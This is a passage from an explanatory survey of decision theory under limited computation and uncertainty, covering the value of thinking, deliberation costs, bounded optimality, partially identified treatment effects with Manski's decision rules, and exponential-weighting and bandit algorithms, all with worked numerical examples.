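With the 80% test, a result of 1 contributes 0.4 to the ticket's expected value and 0.3 to the sure amount's, while a result of 0 contributes 0.1 and 0.3. Choosing before the test gives at most 0.6, from the sure amount, but choosing the better option after each result gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Waiting is strictly better only if some possible result would make the agent prefer a different act.

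Skyrms spells out the theorem's assumptions. The experiment must not change what it measures, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The agent must also be certain that it will update its credences correctly and then choose the best act. If a prisoner expects a mindworm to make him believe the opposite of what an experiment shows, he has good reason to avoid the experiment. The theorem also fails for an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the state of the world. Such an agent may refuse a free look inside a box because it knows what it would choose afterwards and regards that choice as bad news about the contents.

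Updating correctly can itself be very hard to compute. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers an agent that sees a signal and knows the randomised program that produced it, but must work out how likely the signal was in each state. Under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no fast method always finds the best act unless one act is best in every state. This holds even with only two possible signals.

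Finding even an approximately best act can still be hard. Suppose a losing ticket pays 0.1 instead of nothing. An agent that ignores the signal and takes the sure 0.6 always gets at least 60% of the best expected payoff. If some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly, as most computer scientists believe, Liu's result implies that no fast deterministic method can guarantee more than 60% after every signal. An agent that only needs to do well on most signals can run the program many times and count the results, but Liu's guarantee for this method requires a limit on the number of possible signals.

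### Thinking as a source of information

Good's proof concerns experiments, but Skyrms shows that it also works for learning by thought alone if the agent trusts its future thinking. The agent's current credence in a statement, given that its credence after thinking will be r, must be r, a requirement Skyrms calls *condition M*. It implies that the agent's current credence equals the average of its possible later credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

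The 80% test satisfies the condition because the later credence is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, which averages to 0.5. The best option is worth 0.6 at any credence up to 0.6, and above that its value rises with the credence. A graph of this value never bends downwards, so its average height at 0.2 and 0.8 cannot be less than its height at 0.5. This is true whatever thinking produced the later credences.

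The condition fails if the agent expects its thinking to mislead it. An agent might know that an afternoon of thinking would convince it that the digit is 1, whatever the digit was. It would then give up the sure 0.6 for a ticket that it now values at 0.5, so it expects to lose 0.1 by thinking. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe and made sure beforehand that he couldn't act on that belief.

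An agent that violates the condition is also open to a Dutch book that combines bets placed before and after it thinks. A logical inductor approximately satisfies one consequence of the condition, because its current price for a sentence approaches its forecast of the later price. But this holds only in the long run, so it doesn't guarantee that the next hour of thinking will help.

Even an agent that satisfies the condition should not keep thinking whenever it can do so without loss. If it could always do another calculation without loss and always wait another day, it would never choose and never collect the 0.6. Skyrms explains that the theorem compares choosing now with thinking and *then* choosing, so it does not support a policy that never reaches a choice. An agent has to judge a whole policy for thinking, and it can make sure the policy ends by setting a time limit and a default.

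### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Good proposed a standard he called *type II rationality*, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Ordinary, or type I, rationality leaves them out. Under Good's standard, an agent may be right to choose an act that more thought would have shown to be a mistake.

Suppose that, in the choice between the sure 0.6 and the ticket, running the 80% test subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff and doing the exact calculation subtracts 0.11. The agent then has several plans to compare.

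| Plan | Expected payoff after costs |
|---|---|
| Take the sure 0.6 at once | 0.600 |
| Run the test, then compute the digit whatever the result | 0.680 |
| Compute the digit without testing | 0.690 |
| Run the test, then choose | 0.690 |
| Run the test, then compute the digit only if the result is 1 | 0.695 |

After a result of 1, the agent can expect 0.8 from the ticket, or 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if it computes the digit before choosing. The calculation is worth 0.12, slightly more than it costs. After a result of 0, the calculation is worth only 0.08, so the agent should stop.

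Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general method for such comparisons around 1990. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the thinking involved. The agent stops when no computation has a positive value. This makes thinking a planning problem in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are to do a computation or to stop and choose. In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues note that the idea goes back to work by Matheson in 1968, and that Russell and Wefald used their version to control how a program searched for moves in Othello.

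Comparing every plan soon becomes impractical, so a common shortcut looks only one step ahead. In the notation of *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), V(sₜ) is the expected utility of stopping after t units of thought, and κ is the cost of one more unit. The agent continues if

E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] > κ.

This rule can make an agent stop too soon. In the π example, a single test that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, so an agent following the rule would never start testing. But the majority result of 101 independent tests of this kind is right about 84% of the time, which makes the whole series worth about 0.12. If each test reduces the payoff by 0.0001, the agent gives up that gain to avoid losing about 0.01.

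### Stopping when something is good enough

Simon's stopping rule needs less calculation. An agent that *satisfices* sets an *aspiration level*, a payoff it will accept as good enough, and takes the first option it finds that reaches that level.

How well this works depends on the aspiration level. Suppose an agent examines options one at a time, loses 0.02 in value for each one it examines, and is equally likely to find any value from 0 to 1. If the best option so far is worth x, examining one more improves on it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. This average gain equals the 0.02 lost when x is 0.8, so the agent should accept the first option worth at least 0.8. On average, it will examine five options and accept one worth 0.9, for a net value of 0.8. With an aspiration level of 0.5 it would still net 0.71, but with a level of 0.99 it would need to examine about 100 options and would net about −1.

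In this example, satisficing with the right aspiration level is the same as comparing the value of another look with its cost. But an agent needs to know the range of options to calculate that level, and Simon had in mind people who "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Reinhard Selten in which the agent has a separate aspiration level for each goal and raises or lowers it depending on which options turn out to be feasible. Selten's theory works without an overall measure of value but doesn't guarantee that the agent stops at the right time.

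An agent can also be confident enough to act and still have good reason to keep thinking. After seven rounds of testing, the agent with the cipher has a credence of about 0.996 that its number is prime. Using the number is now better than discarding it, with an expected utility of about 0.63. But three more rounds would catch nearly all the remaining composites and raise the expected utility by about 0.36. Since each round takes a computer only a fraction of a second, stopping as soon as the number was good enough to use would be a mistake.

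### Deciding how long to decide

Deciding when to stop thinking itself takes thought. In the table of plans, the best plan gains 0.095 over taking the sure amount at once. If comparing the plans reduces the payoff by 0.1, the agent would do better to take the sure amount without comparing them. The agent could first estimate whether the comparison is worthwhile, but that estimate would also reduce the payoff, and so on without end. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that at some point an agent must simply choose, without evaluating the process that led to the choice. The regress gives some support to Savage's suspicion that a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking would end in paradox.

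Elga and Rayo treat expected utility as a standard for judging Watson's thinking from outside, without requiring him to calculate it. His choice to examine part of a sentence can meet the standard even if nobody works out its expected utility. This removes the paradox, but Watson still needs a way to choose well.

An agent that has solved many similar problems may have a good idea of how much another minute of thinking usually helps, and recalling this takes almost no effort. An agent can also set limits on the value of further thinking. Before costs, the best course of further thinking is worth at least as much as the best single step and no more than learning the answer outright. For the agent with the 55% tests, this puts the value between 0 and 0.2, so it can reject any series of tests that costs more than 0.2.

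A fixed rule, such as always looking the same number of moves ahead in chess, makes even that estimate unnecessary. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, agree that such rules are useful but see no reason to think they are the best available.

### Choosing the program in advance

Russell and Subramanian propose that a designer choose the agent's whole program before it faces any decisions. They object to type II rationality because it requires the best thinking for each decision, and that thinking may be harder to find than the best act. They also reject a standard that requires only an eventual right answer, since a chess program could meet it and still take 10^50 times too long to move.

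A program is *bounded-optimal* for a given machine and range of environments if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected payoff there. It maximises V(l, M, E), the average payoff of program l on machine M across the environments E. This payoff includes the effects of any delay, even time spent deciding what to think about, so the regress does not arise. A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold only 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected result in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which one.

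They do find the best program in some simple cases. Each program consists of ready-made procedures, each with a running time t and a quality q, the expected payoff of the act it recommends. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If every second reduces the payoff by c, it runs the procedure with the largest q − ct.

An unknown deadline makes the choice less obvious. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce results of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A signal to act is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent gets nothing if no procedure has finished by then. The 7-second procedure gives the best result, but it has only a 0.3 chance of finishing in time, so its expected quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one has an expected quality of 0.5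 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 5-second procedure alone does equally well, and no program made from these three does better.

A designer who doesn't know how urgent the agent's decisions will be can combine programs suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent runs them in turn until the signal to act arrives or a result reaches a suitable aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian prove that such a combined program, run on a machine four times as fast, does at least as well as the best program for any particular pattern of deadlines. So satisficing can be part of a nearly optimal program, as long as the designer sets the right aspiration level.

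The designer still has to think to find the program, but only once. If the search reduces utility by 100 and the program adds 0.095 on each decision, the gains make up for the search after about 1,050 decisions. Bounded optimality is therefore a much better answer to the regress for an agent that faces the same sort of problem many times than for an agent with one unusual choice.

Bounded optimality also doesn't help with a bet on a single digit of π, since the best program for that is the one with the right answer built in. Someone has to specify a range of problems and how likely each one is, as with MacFie's plausibility functions. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for more complicated programs. They add that a learning agent may have no single best program and may have to keep rewriting itself.

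### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists use a similar idea to explain how people think. *Resource-rational analysis* assumes that a mind makes the best use of its limited computational resources. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes this as treating bounded rationality as optimality under constraints rather than as a departure from optimality. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) includes a penalty for thinking in the agent's utility function, and provides a framework for modelling agents that choose how much effort to put into thinking as their situation changes.

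A model like this can fit behaviour without describing how anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who says people behave *as if* they had solved an optimisation problem concedes that they did not solve it. Simon wanted to know what search procedures and stopping rules people actually use. The costs also need independent support. After the 80% test gives a result of 1, computing the digit is optimal if it costs less than 0.12, and stopping is optimal if it costs more. A researcher who can choose the cost afterwards can therefore call either decision rational.

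Several researchers now apply the approach to language models, whose computation is easier to measure. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* distinguishes how difficult a problem is from how much further work on it would help. An agent that hasn't solved a problem may still have a useful next step, or it may have nothing left worth trying. To measure the benefit of further work, the paper suggests running a model on the same problem repeatedly and randomly assigning each run a limit on how much text it can generate before answering.

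When several problems share one budget, an agent also has to consider what else it could do with its time. If another minute would raise its chance of solving one problem by 5 percentage points and its chance of solving an equally valuable one by 20, it should switch to the second, even if the first is still worth the minute by itself. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) tested six leading language models on sets of problems with a shared budget. Five did substantial work on more than half of the problems, but only one passed a 50% reference rate for changing strategy in response to new evidence and the remaining budget.

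## Choosing when no evidence can narrow the possibilities

Sometimes an agent's choice depends on a fact that neither more thought nor more data would reveal. In the drug trial described earlier, an extreme case, no amount of data could change the regulator's credences. More often, data narrow the possibilities to a certain range but no further.

### A range that never shrinks

Suppose a health service has to choose between treatments A and B for a large group of patients. Long experience shows that A cures half of them. In a trial, doctors gave B to a random sample of these patients but found out what happened to only 60% of them, of whom 70% recovered. So 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of the sample is known to have recovered. B's success rate is 0.42 if none of the missing patients recovered and 0.82 if all of them did.

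A trial ten times as large would probably have ten times as many missing patients, so B's success rate could still be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.82. The width of that range, 0.4, is the fraction of patients with no recorded outcome. A larger sample reduces only the error from chance in which patients are picked. Economists call a quantity *partially identified* if unlimited data of a given kind and the researcher's assumptions confine it to a range but not to a single value.

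Some ranges are too wide to be much use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports that response rates for recent American election polls are commonly below 2%. If 2% of the people contacted respond and 55% of those favour a candidate, the candidate's support among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

To narrow the range, the health service needs either a different kind of data, such as hospital records for the missing patients, or an assumption about those patients. Researchers often assume that data are *missing at random*, which here means that the missing patients recovered at the same rate as the others. B's success rate would then be 0.7. But the assumption is doubtful if patients stopped coming because they felt worse or better.

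A weaker assumption may be enough. If the missing patients' recovery rate was within 0.2 of the others', it was between 0.5 and 0.9. B's success rate is then between 0.62 and 0.78, so B is better than A. In fact, B is better as long as more than a fifth of the missing patients recovered.

Assumptions can also let us combine several sets of data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives an example with three clinicians whose records put their patients' chance of survival at 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1. If the chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. These limits come from the second and third clinicians' ranges, although the first clinician's range is the narrowest.

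Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI systems based on current machine learning will be better than people at finding credible assumptions about missing data.

### Four rules that disagree

Suppose the health service has no good reason to assume anything about the missing patients. B might be better or worse than A, and the service wants as many patients as possible to recover. It could use any of four rules.

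The first is to maximise expected utility using an even prior, which treats every success rate for B from 0.42 to 0.82 as equally likely. B's average success rate is then 0.62, so the service gives everyone B.

The second rule, *maximin*, picks the option whose worst possible result is best. A cures 50% of patients whatever happened to the missing patients, while B might cure only 42%, so under this rule everyone gets A.

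The third rule, *minimax regret*, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's *regret* is how much worse it does than the best option in the same state of the world. Giving everyone A has a regret of 0.32 if B's success rate is 0.82. Giving everyone B has a regret of at most 0.08, which occurs if B's rate is 0.42, so the rule gives everyone B.

The fourth rule is also minimax regret, but it allows the service to divide the patients between the treatments. Suppose a share s of them get B. If B's success rate is 0.82, the regret is 0.32 × (1 − s), from the patients who got A. If B's rate is 0.42, the regret is 0.08 × s, from the patients who got B. Raising s reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at s = 0.8, where both are 0.064.

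| Rule | Patients who get B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with an even prior | All | B averages 0.62, against 0.5 for A |
| Maximin | None | B's worst result is 0.42, against 0.5 for A |
| Minimax regret, one treatment for everyone | All | B's largest regret is 0.08, against 0.32 for A |
| Minimax regret, shares allowed | 80% | The largest regret is 0.064 |

The choice under the first two rules would be the same even if the patients could be divided. Dividing them counts as protection against both possible mistakes only under minimax regret.

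### Choosing without accepting one theory

Manski's 2026 paper applies this approach to scientific theories. Philosophers say that evidence *underdetermines* a choice between theories when it fits more than one of them. A common response is to accept the simplest theory that fits. The economist Milton Friedman recommended simplicity as one guide in 1953 but admitted that the choice must be partly arbitrary.

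Manski objects that nobody has given a good reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true, or that accepting one of them leads to better decisions. In the trial, the simple theory that the missing patients were like the others favours B, but the theory that none of them recovered is about as simple and favours A. Instead of accepting either one, the health service can treat every theory that fits the evidence as a possible state and apply a decision rule to all of them.

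He makes a similar criticism of how medical researchers use statistical tests. By convention, a test allows a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that is better. These percentages are set without considering how much harm each mistake would do. Regret includes that harm, because it is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the resulting loss. If a new treatment cures 2 percentage points fewer patients than the old one, a 5% chance of adopting it gives a regret of 0.1 points. If it cures 30 points more, a 20% chance of rejecting it gives a regret of 6 points, sixty times as much.

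Climate policy has the same problem on a larger scale. Several dozen groups run climate models, and past data don't show which model is best. Researchers usually combine the models' results into a single projection. In 2021, Manski and two colleagues instead treated each credible model as possibly correct. They used minimax regret to balance the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

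Manski admits that a planner who does this can call the policy reasonable but not optimal. The planner could claim optimality by accepting a single theory, but that claim would be only as credible as the theory.

### Should a prior settle it?

A Bayesian would object that the health service should estimate what fraction of the missing patients recovered. If the estimate is above one fifth, it should give everyone B, and if below, A. A service that refuses to make an estimate and gives everyone A still acts just as it would if its estimate were below one fifth.

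Dividing the patients looks even worse from this point of view. Unless its estimate is exactly one fifth, the service would expect more recoveries if it gave everyone the same treatment. Even at exactly one fifth, giving 80% of patients B is no better than any other division.

The usual reply is that the prior alone would then determine the choice. Suppose one planner estimates that a tenth of the missing patients recovered and another estimates that half did. The first puts B's success rate at 0.46 and chooses A, while the second puts it at 0.62 and chooses B. On most questions, enough data would lead the two planners to agree, but here they will still disagree after a trial of a million patients. Dominitz and Manski add that researchers usually have little credible basis for choosing a prior on assumptions about missing data.

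Choosing an even prior does not solve this, because a prior that is even on one scale is uneven on another. The service could instead measure B by the number of patients treated per recovery, which is between about 1.22 and 2.38. An even prior over that range gives B an average success rate of about 0.58, compared with 0.62 for an even prior over success rates. If A cured 60% of patients, the service would choose A using the prior over patients per recovery and B using the prior over success rates.

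This reply is a good reason to distrust the prior, but the other rules are no less arbitrary. No data favour maximin over minimax regret either, and choosing between them is a judgement that affects the result as much as a prior would. A prior at least makes that judgement explicit, so people who know something about the missing patients can argue with it.

An agent can also keep a *set of credences*, which contains every prior it considers reasonable. If the priors in the set give estimates between 0.3 and 0.6 for the missing patients, B's expected success rate is between 0.54 and 0.66. B is then the better choice under every prior in the set, so the agent doesn't have to choose among them. If the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5, B's expected rate is between 0.46 and 0.62, so B is better under some priors and worse under others, and the agent needs another rule. If it applies maximin to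 these expected rates, it chooses A, and if it uses minimax regret with shares, it gives B to 75% of patients.

A set of credences lets an agent use what it knows without claiming to know more, but the agent still has to decide which priors to include. More data of the same kind can't narrow the estimates, because every prior in the set gives those data the same probability.

### Caution and irrelevant options

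Savage complained in 1951 that maximin is too pessimistic, because it ranks options only by their worst possible outcomes. If B's success rate were between 0.49 and 0.99, a service following maximin would still choose A, giving up a possible gain of 0.49 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01. If the service had no data on B, B's worst possible rate would be 0, so under maximin the service would choose A even if A cured only one patient in a hundred.

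An agent can account for a possible disaster by giving it a very low utility, which also makes the other rules more cautious, so the risk of disaster is a weak reason to choose maximin. Maximin is also equally cautious when the possible loss is trivial.

Another problem with minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the recommendation. Suppose the service, which must give everyone the same treatment, learns of a third treatment, C. C would cure 90% of patients if B's success rate is 0.42 but only 10% if B's rate is 0.82, and its success rate falls linearly in between.

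| Treatment | Cured if B's rate is 0.42 | Cured if B's rate is 0.82 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | 0.72 |

Under this rule, the service should switch from B to A if C becomes available, even though C ranks last of the three. With or without C, maximin picks A, and expected utility with an even prior picks B.

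Adding C gives the service no information about how well A or B works. Whoever draws up the list of options could also steer the choice from B to A by adding a treatment that nobody will use. A defender could say that C does change how much the service might lose by choosing B, because if B's success rate is 0.42, the service could have cured 90% of its patients.

### States that nobody has listed

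All these rules start from a list of possible states. Manski says that decision theory deals with "known unknowns" and doesn't attempt to cover possibilities the agent has never conceived. If B causes heart disease ten years later and nobody has thought of this, an agent using maximin won't count it as B's worst case, and an agent using a prior will give it no credence.

Adding a state in which anything might happen does not help much. If both A and B could then have any success rate from 0 to 1, they would tie under maximin, and each would go to half the patients under minimax regret, so the trial would make no difference. Dominitz and Manski suggest the word "nihilist" for someone who ignores credible information in this way. They also point out that an agent whose list of possible states is too short may wrongly reject an option as certain to be no better than another.

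Unlisted states also weaken the argument that credences must obey the laws of probability. An agent that sells tickets on both heads and tails too cheaply, like the earlier agent that sold tickets on both values of a digit of π, loses money in every listed state. But if the coin rolls down a drain before anyone sees how it landed, neither ticket pays and the agent keeps the price of both. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) concludes that Dutch book arguments do not apply when unforeseen events are possible.

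The same paper proposes a way to allow for such events in advance. It assumes that an option would do as well in an unforeseen event as in similar foreseen ones. For example, the health service might give liver damage from B a probability of 0.03, add 0.02 for unforeseen harms that are about as bad, and then decide as if liver damage had a probability of 0.05. This method is easy to apply, but it provides no protection against something much worse than any harm the agent has foreseen.

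Other researchers study how an agent should change its credences after thinking of a new possibility. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*. When an agent discovers a new state, the rule reduces its credences in all the old states by the same proportion. This is the reverse of Bayes' rule, which increases the credences in the remaining states by the same proportion when the agent rules a state out.

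Suppose the service has a credence of 0.75 that B is better than A and 0.25 that it is worse. Then somebody suggests that B's patients might all relapse within a year. If the service gives this new state a credence of 0.2, the other two fall to 0.6 and 0.2, so the first is still three times as likely as the second. If the service later rules out the relapse, its credences return to 0.75 and 0.25.

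The rule doesn't determine how much credence the new state should get, and its results can depend on how the agent described the old states. Suppose the service has considered only two reasons why patients went missing, that B had cured them or that they were too ill to travel, and gives each a credence of 0.5. It then realises that they might have recovered without B's help. If it treats this as a new state with a credence of 0.2, the two old credences fall to 0.4, and the credence that the missing patients recovered rises to 0.6. But if it had originally described the first reason as "they had recovered", the same idea would only divide that state in two, and the rule would leave the credence that they recovered at 0.5 instead of raising it to 0.6.

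New evidence may also make an agent aware of a new possibility, as when a laboratory finds a virus that nobody knew existed. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) proposes a rule called extended Bayesianism for agents that learn something and become aware of more possibilities at the same time. If an agent learns something without becoming aware of new possibilities, the rule is the same as ordinary Bayesian updating. But this rule and Karni and Vierø's apply only after the agent has thought of the new possibility, so the health service can't use either to decide what to do about a side effect that nobody has imagined.

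### When a simple rule predicts better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that when agents can't list the possible states or trust their probabilities, a simple rule can do better than a complex model. A complex model can fit accidental features of past data, which makes its predictions worse when conditions change.

Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2022) tested this on Google Flu Trends in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*. Google used web searches to estimate what percentage of visits to American doctors were related to flu. Its first model used 45 variables chosen from 50 million search queries, and failed to predict the swine flu outbreak of 2009. The revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

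The researchers compared Google's estimates with a rule that has nothing to adjust and predicts that this week's percentage will equal last week's official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.38 percentage points, and the rule's predictions were off by 0.20.

That comparison used official figures revised after their first release, which a forecaster would not have had at the time. With the original figures, the simple rule still did much better than Google, with an average error of 0.27 points compared with 0.42. A slightly more complex statistical model, which also used only last week's figure but adjusted two numbers to fit past data, did better still on this measure, with an average error of 0.24.

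In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (2021), the economist Jennifer Castle argues that the rule of copying last week's figure did well because it adapts quickly, not because it is simple. If the average suddenly rises from 2% to 5%, a model that keeps predicting 2% will be wrong by about 3 points every week until someone updates it, while the rule makes that mistake once. Both are equally simple, and a complex model can also adapt to sudden changes if its designers build it to do so.

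Castle also points out that the rule cannot forecast an exponentially growing epidemic. If cases double every week, its prediction will always be half the true figure. Katsikopoulos and his co-authors responded in *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* with a second simple rule, which predicts that the latest trend will continue. If the weekly figures are 1, 2 and 4, and the trend is the change from one week to the next, this rule predicts 6. That is closer to the true figure of 8 than the first rule's prediction of 4, but still too low. The forecaster also has to decide when to switch from one rule to the other.

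*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 models for choosing an investment portfolio against putting the same amount into every asset. No model was consistently better than equal shares across seven datasets, because errors in estimating risks and returns outweighed the gains from optimising. This shows that equal shares are hard to beat reliably, but it doesn't show that they are best.

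Flu forecasters and investors soon find out how well their rules are working, so they can drop a bad one. The health service has no record of what happened to its missing patients. It could adopt a simple rule, such as always giving half the patients each treatment, but without that record it couldn't tell whether another rule would have cured more people.

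## Learning from rewards which methods of inference to trust

A forecaster who compares two rules every week soon finds out which one predicts better. An agent that faces many decisions can likewise try out all its methods of guessing and rely more on the ones that earn more reward. It doesn't need to know why a method works or assign probabilities to the facts it bets on. How well it can do depends largely on whether it sees the results that the methods it didn't follow would have produced.

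### When every method's result is visible

Suppose an agent has N methods for answering yes-or-no questions, such as statistical models, rules of thumb and programs that search for proofs. In each round, every method gives an answer, and the agent acts on one of these answers and then learns the right one. The agent can therefore count every method's mistakes, including those of the methods it didn't follow.

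*Exponential weighting* uses these counts to choose a method. The agent gives a method that has made M mistakes a weight of e^(−ηM), where η, the *learning rate*, is a small positive number. It then picks a method at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) traces the rule to Vovk in 1990, with later work by Littlestone and Warmuth and by Freund and Schapire.

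The agent's regret here is its expected number of mistakes minus the number that the best single method made. *MetaCURL* (2024) gives the standard result that after T rounds the regret is at most

(ln N)/η + Tη/8.

A high learning rate makes the first term small and the second large. The bound is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √((T ln N)/2).

For 100 methods and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.061 and the regret is at most about 152, or 0.015 a round. If the best method makes 3,000 mistakes, the agent should expect to make at most about 3,152. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds one method has made 300 mistakes and the other 99 have made 400 each. Each of the 99 then has about 0.0023 times the leader's weight, and the agent follows the leader with probability about 0.81.

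The proof tracks the total weight of the methods, which starts at N and is always at least the best method's weight. If the best method makes M* mistakes, its weight ends at e^(−ηM*). In a round where the agent has probability p of making a mistake, the methods that are wrong hold a share p of the total weight. By a standard inequality, the total then shrinks to at most e^(−ηp + η²/8) times its previous size. So if A is the agent's expected number of mistakes over all T rounds, −ηM* ≤ ln N − ηA + Tη²/8. Rearranging this gives the bound on A − M*.

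This argument works for any sequence of right answers. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) analyses methods of this kind without assuming anything about where the sequence comes from. Reichenbach's rule, by contrast, needed frequencies to have limits, and even then nobody could tell how good its guesses would be after 10,000 trials. But exponential weighting only makes the agent do about as well as its best method, so if all 100 methods are useless, the agent's guesses will be useless too.

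The agent also has to choose at random. Suppose it has two methods, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. If its choices between them were predictable, whoever set the questions could make it wrong in all 10,000 rounds, although one of the two methods would be wrong in at most 5,000. Random choice prevents this as long as the right answer doesn't depend on which method the agent happens to pick.

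An agent that doesn't know how many rounds there will be can lower its learning rate as it goes. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves a bound of √(T ln N) for this version, which is about 215 in the example. Increasing the number of methods from 100 to a million raises the original bound only from 152 to 263.

### When the agent sees only its own payoff

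A doctor who gives a patient treatment A doesn't find out how the same patient would have done on treatment B. Researchers call decisions like this *bandit problems*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler learns nothing about the machines she doesn't play.

*Exp4*, an algorithm that Auer and colleagues published in 2002, adapts exponential weighting to this case. Each method recommends one of K options, and each option has a loss between 0 and 1. The agent picks a method at random according to the weights, takes the option it recommends and sees that option's loss. It then updates the weights using an estimated loss for every method, as described in *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (2023). If a method recommended the option that the agent took, its estimated loss is the actual loss divided by the probability that the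 agent would take that option. Otherwise, its estimated loss is 0.

Suppose that methods with 20% of the weight recommend option A, which has a loss of 1, and the rest recommend B. With probability 0.2, the agent takes A and estimates the loss of each method that recommended A as 1/0.2 = 5. With probability 0.8, it takes B and estimates the loss of each of those methods as 0. The average estimate is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is the true loss, although any single estimate may be far off.

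Some versions of Exp4, including the one in *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015), also make the agent take a completely random option now and then. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that the regret bound holds without this step.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a regret bound of (ln N)/η + KTη/2 for a fixed learning rate η, which is √(2TK ln N) at the best rate. For N = 100 methods, K = 10 options and T = 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 960, or 0.096 a round. An agent that sees every option's reward has a bound of 0.015 a round, and matching that would take 400,000 rounds, forty times as many.

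Even a better algorithm could not avoid most of this extra regret. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) prove in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that the lowest regret any agent can guarantee is of the order of √(TK ln(N/K)), when there are at least as many methods (N) as options (K) and enough rounds (T). An earlier algorithm by Kale achieves this regret up to a constant factor. When the agent sees every option's result, the lowest regret is of the order of √(T ln N), so the missing information multiplies the regret by roughly √K.

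In the proof, the options come in pairs, and exactly one option in each pair is right in every round. Each method recommends options from only one pair. All the methods are right half the time except one hidden method, which is right slightly more often, with probability 1/2 + ε. By trying an option, the agent learns which option in that pair was right but nothing about the other pairs, so it has to examine the pairs one at a time. Each pair takes about (ln n)/ε² rounds, where n is the number of methods for that pair. If the agent has too few rounds to examine every pair this way, it will probably miss the hidden method and earn about ε less per round than it would by following that method.

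Some methods are themselves still learning. If a method learns only in the rounds when the agent follows it, a few bad early results may lead the agent to drop a method that would have become the best with practice. *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (2017) gives an example with three possible sequences of losses. For every way of choosing between methods, the agent's average regret stays above zero on at least one of these sequences, however many rounds it plays. The 2012 survey describes a version of Exp4 for methods that can learn from every round, but its bound on regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464 and √T is 100.

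### Why a method should come with a promise

Exp4 needs random choices, and its regret includes the payoffs of options the agent never took. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a standard of rationality that uses neither. In their theory, only the option the agent takes has a payoff, which avoids problems when an option's value depends on whether the agent takes it. They call an agent that meets their standard a *boundedly rational inductive agent*.

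Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent that follows whichever method has earned the highest average reward can settle on a worse method if it doesn't test them at random. Suppose the agent picks a number from a list in each round and receives that number as its reward. The list is 0.2 and 0.4 in even rounds and 0.6 and 0.9 in odd rounds. The first method always picks the largest number. The second picks the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest number if none is above 0.5. If the agent tests the first method only in even rounds and the second only in odd rounds, their average rewards are 0.4 and 0.6. The agent will then prefer the second method and earn 0.3 less than it could have in every odd round.

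Any fixed schedule of tests gives misleading results for some series of decisions. Testing the methods on alternate odd rounds would work in this example, but the lists could follow a pattern that matches that schedule too. Choosing the test rounds at random would solve the problem, as random assignment does in a medical trial.

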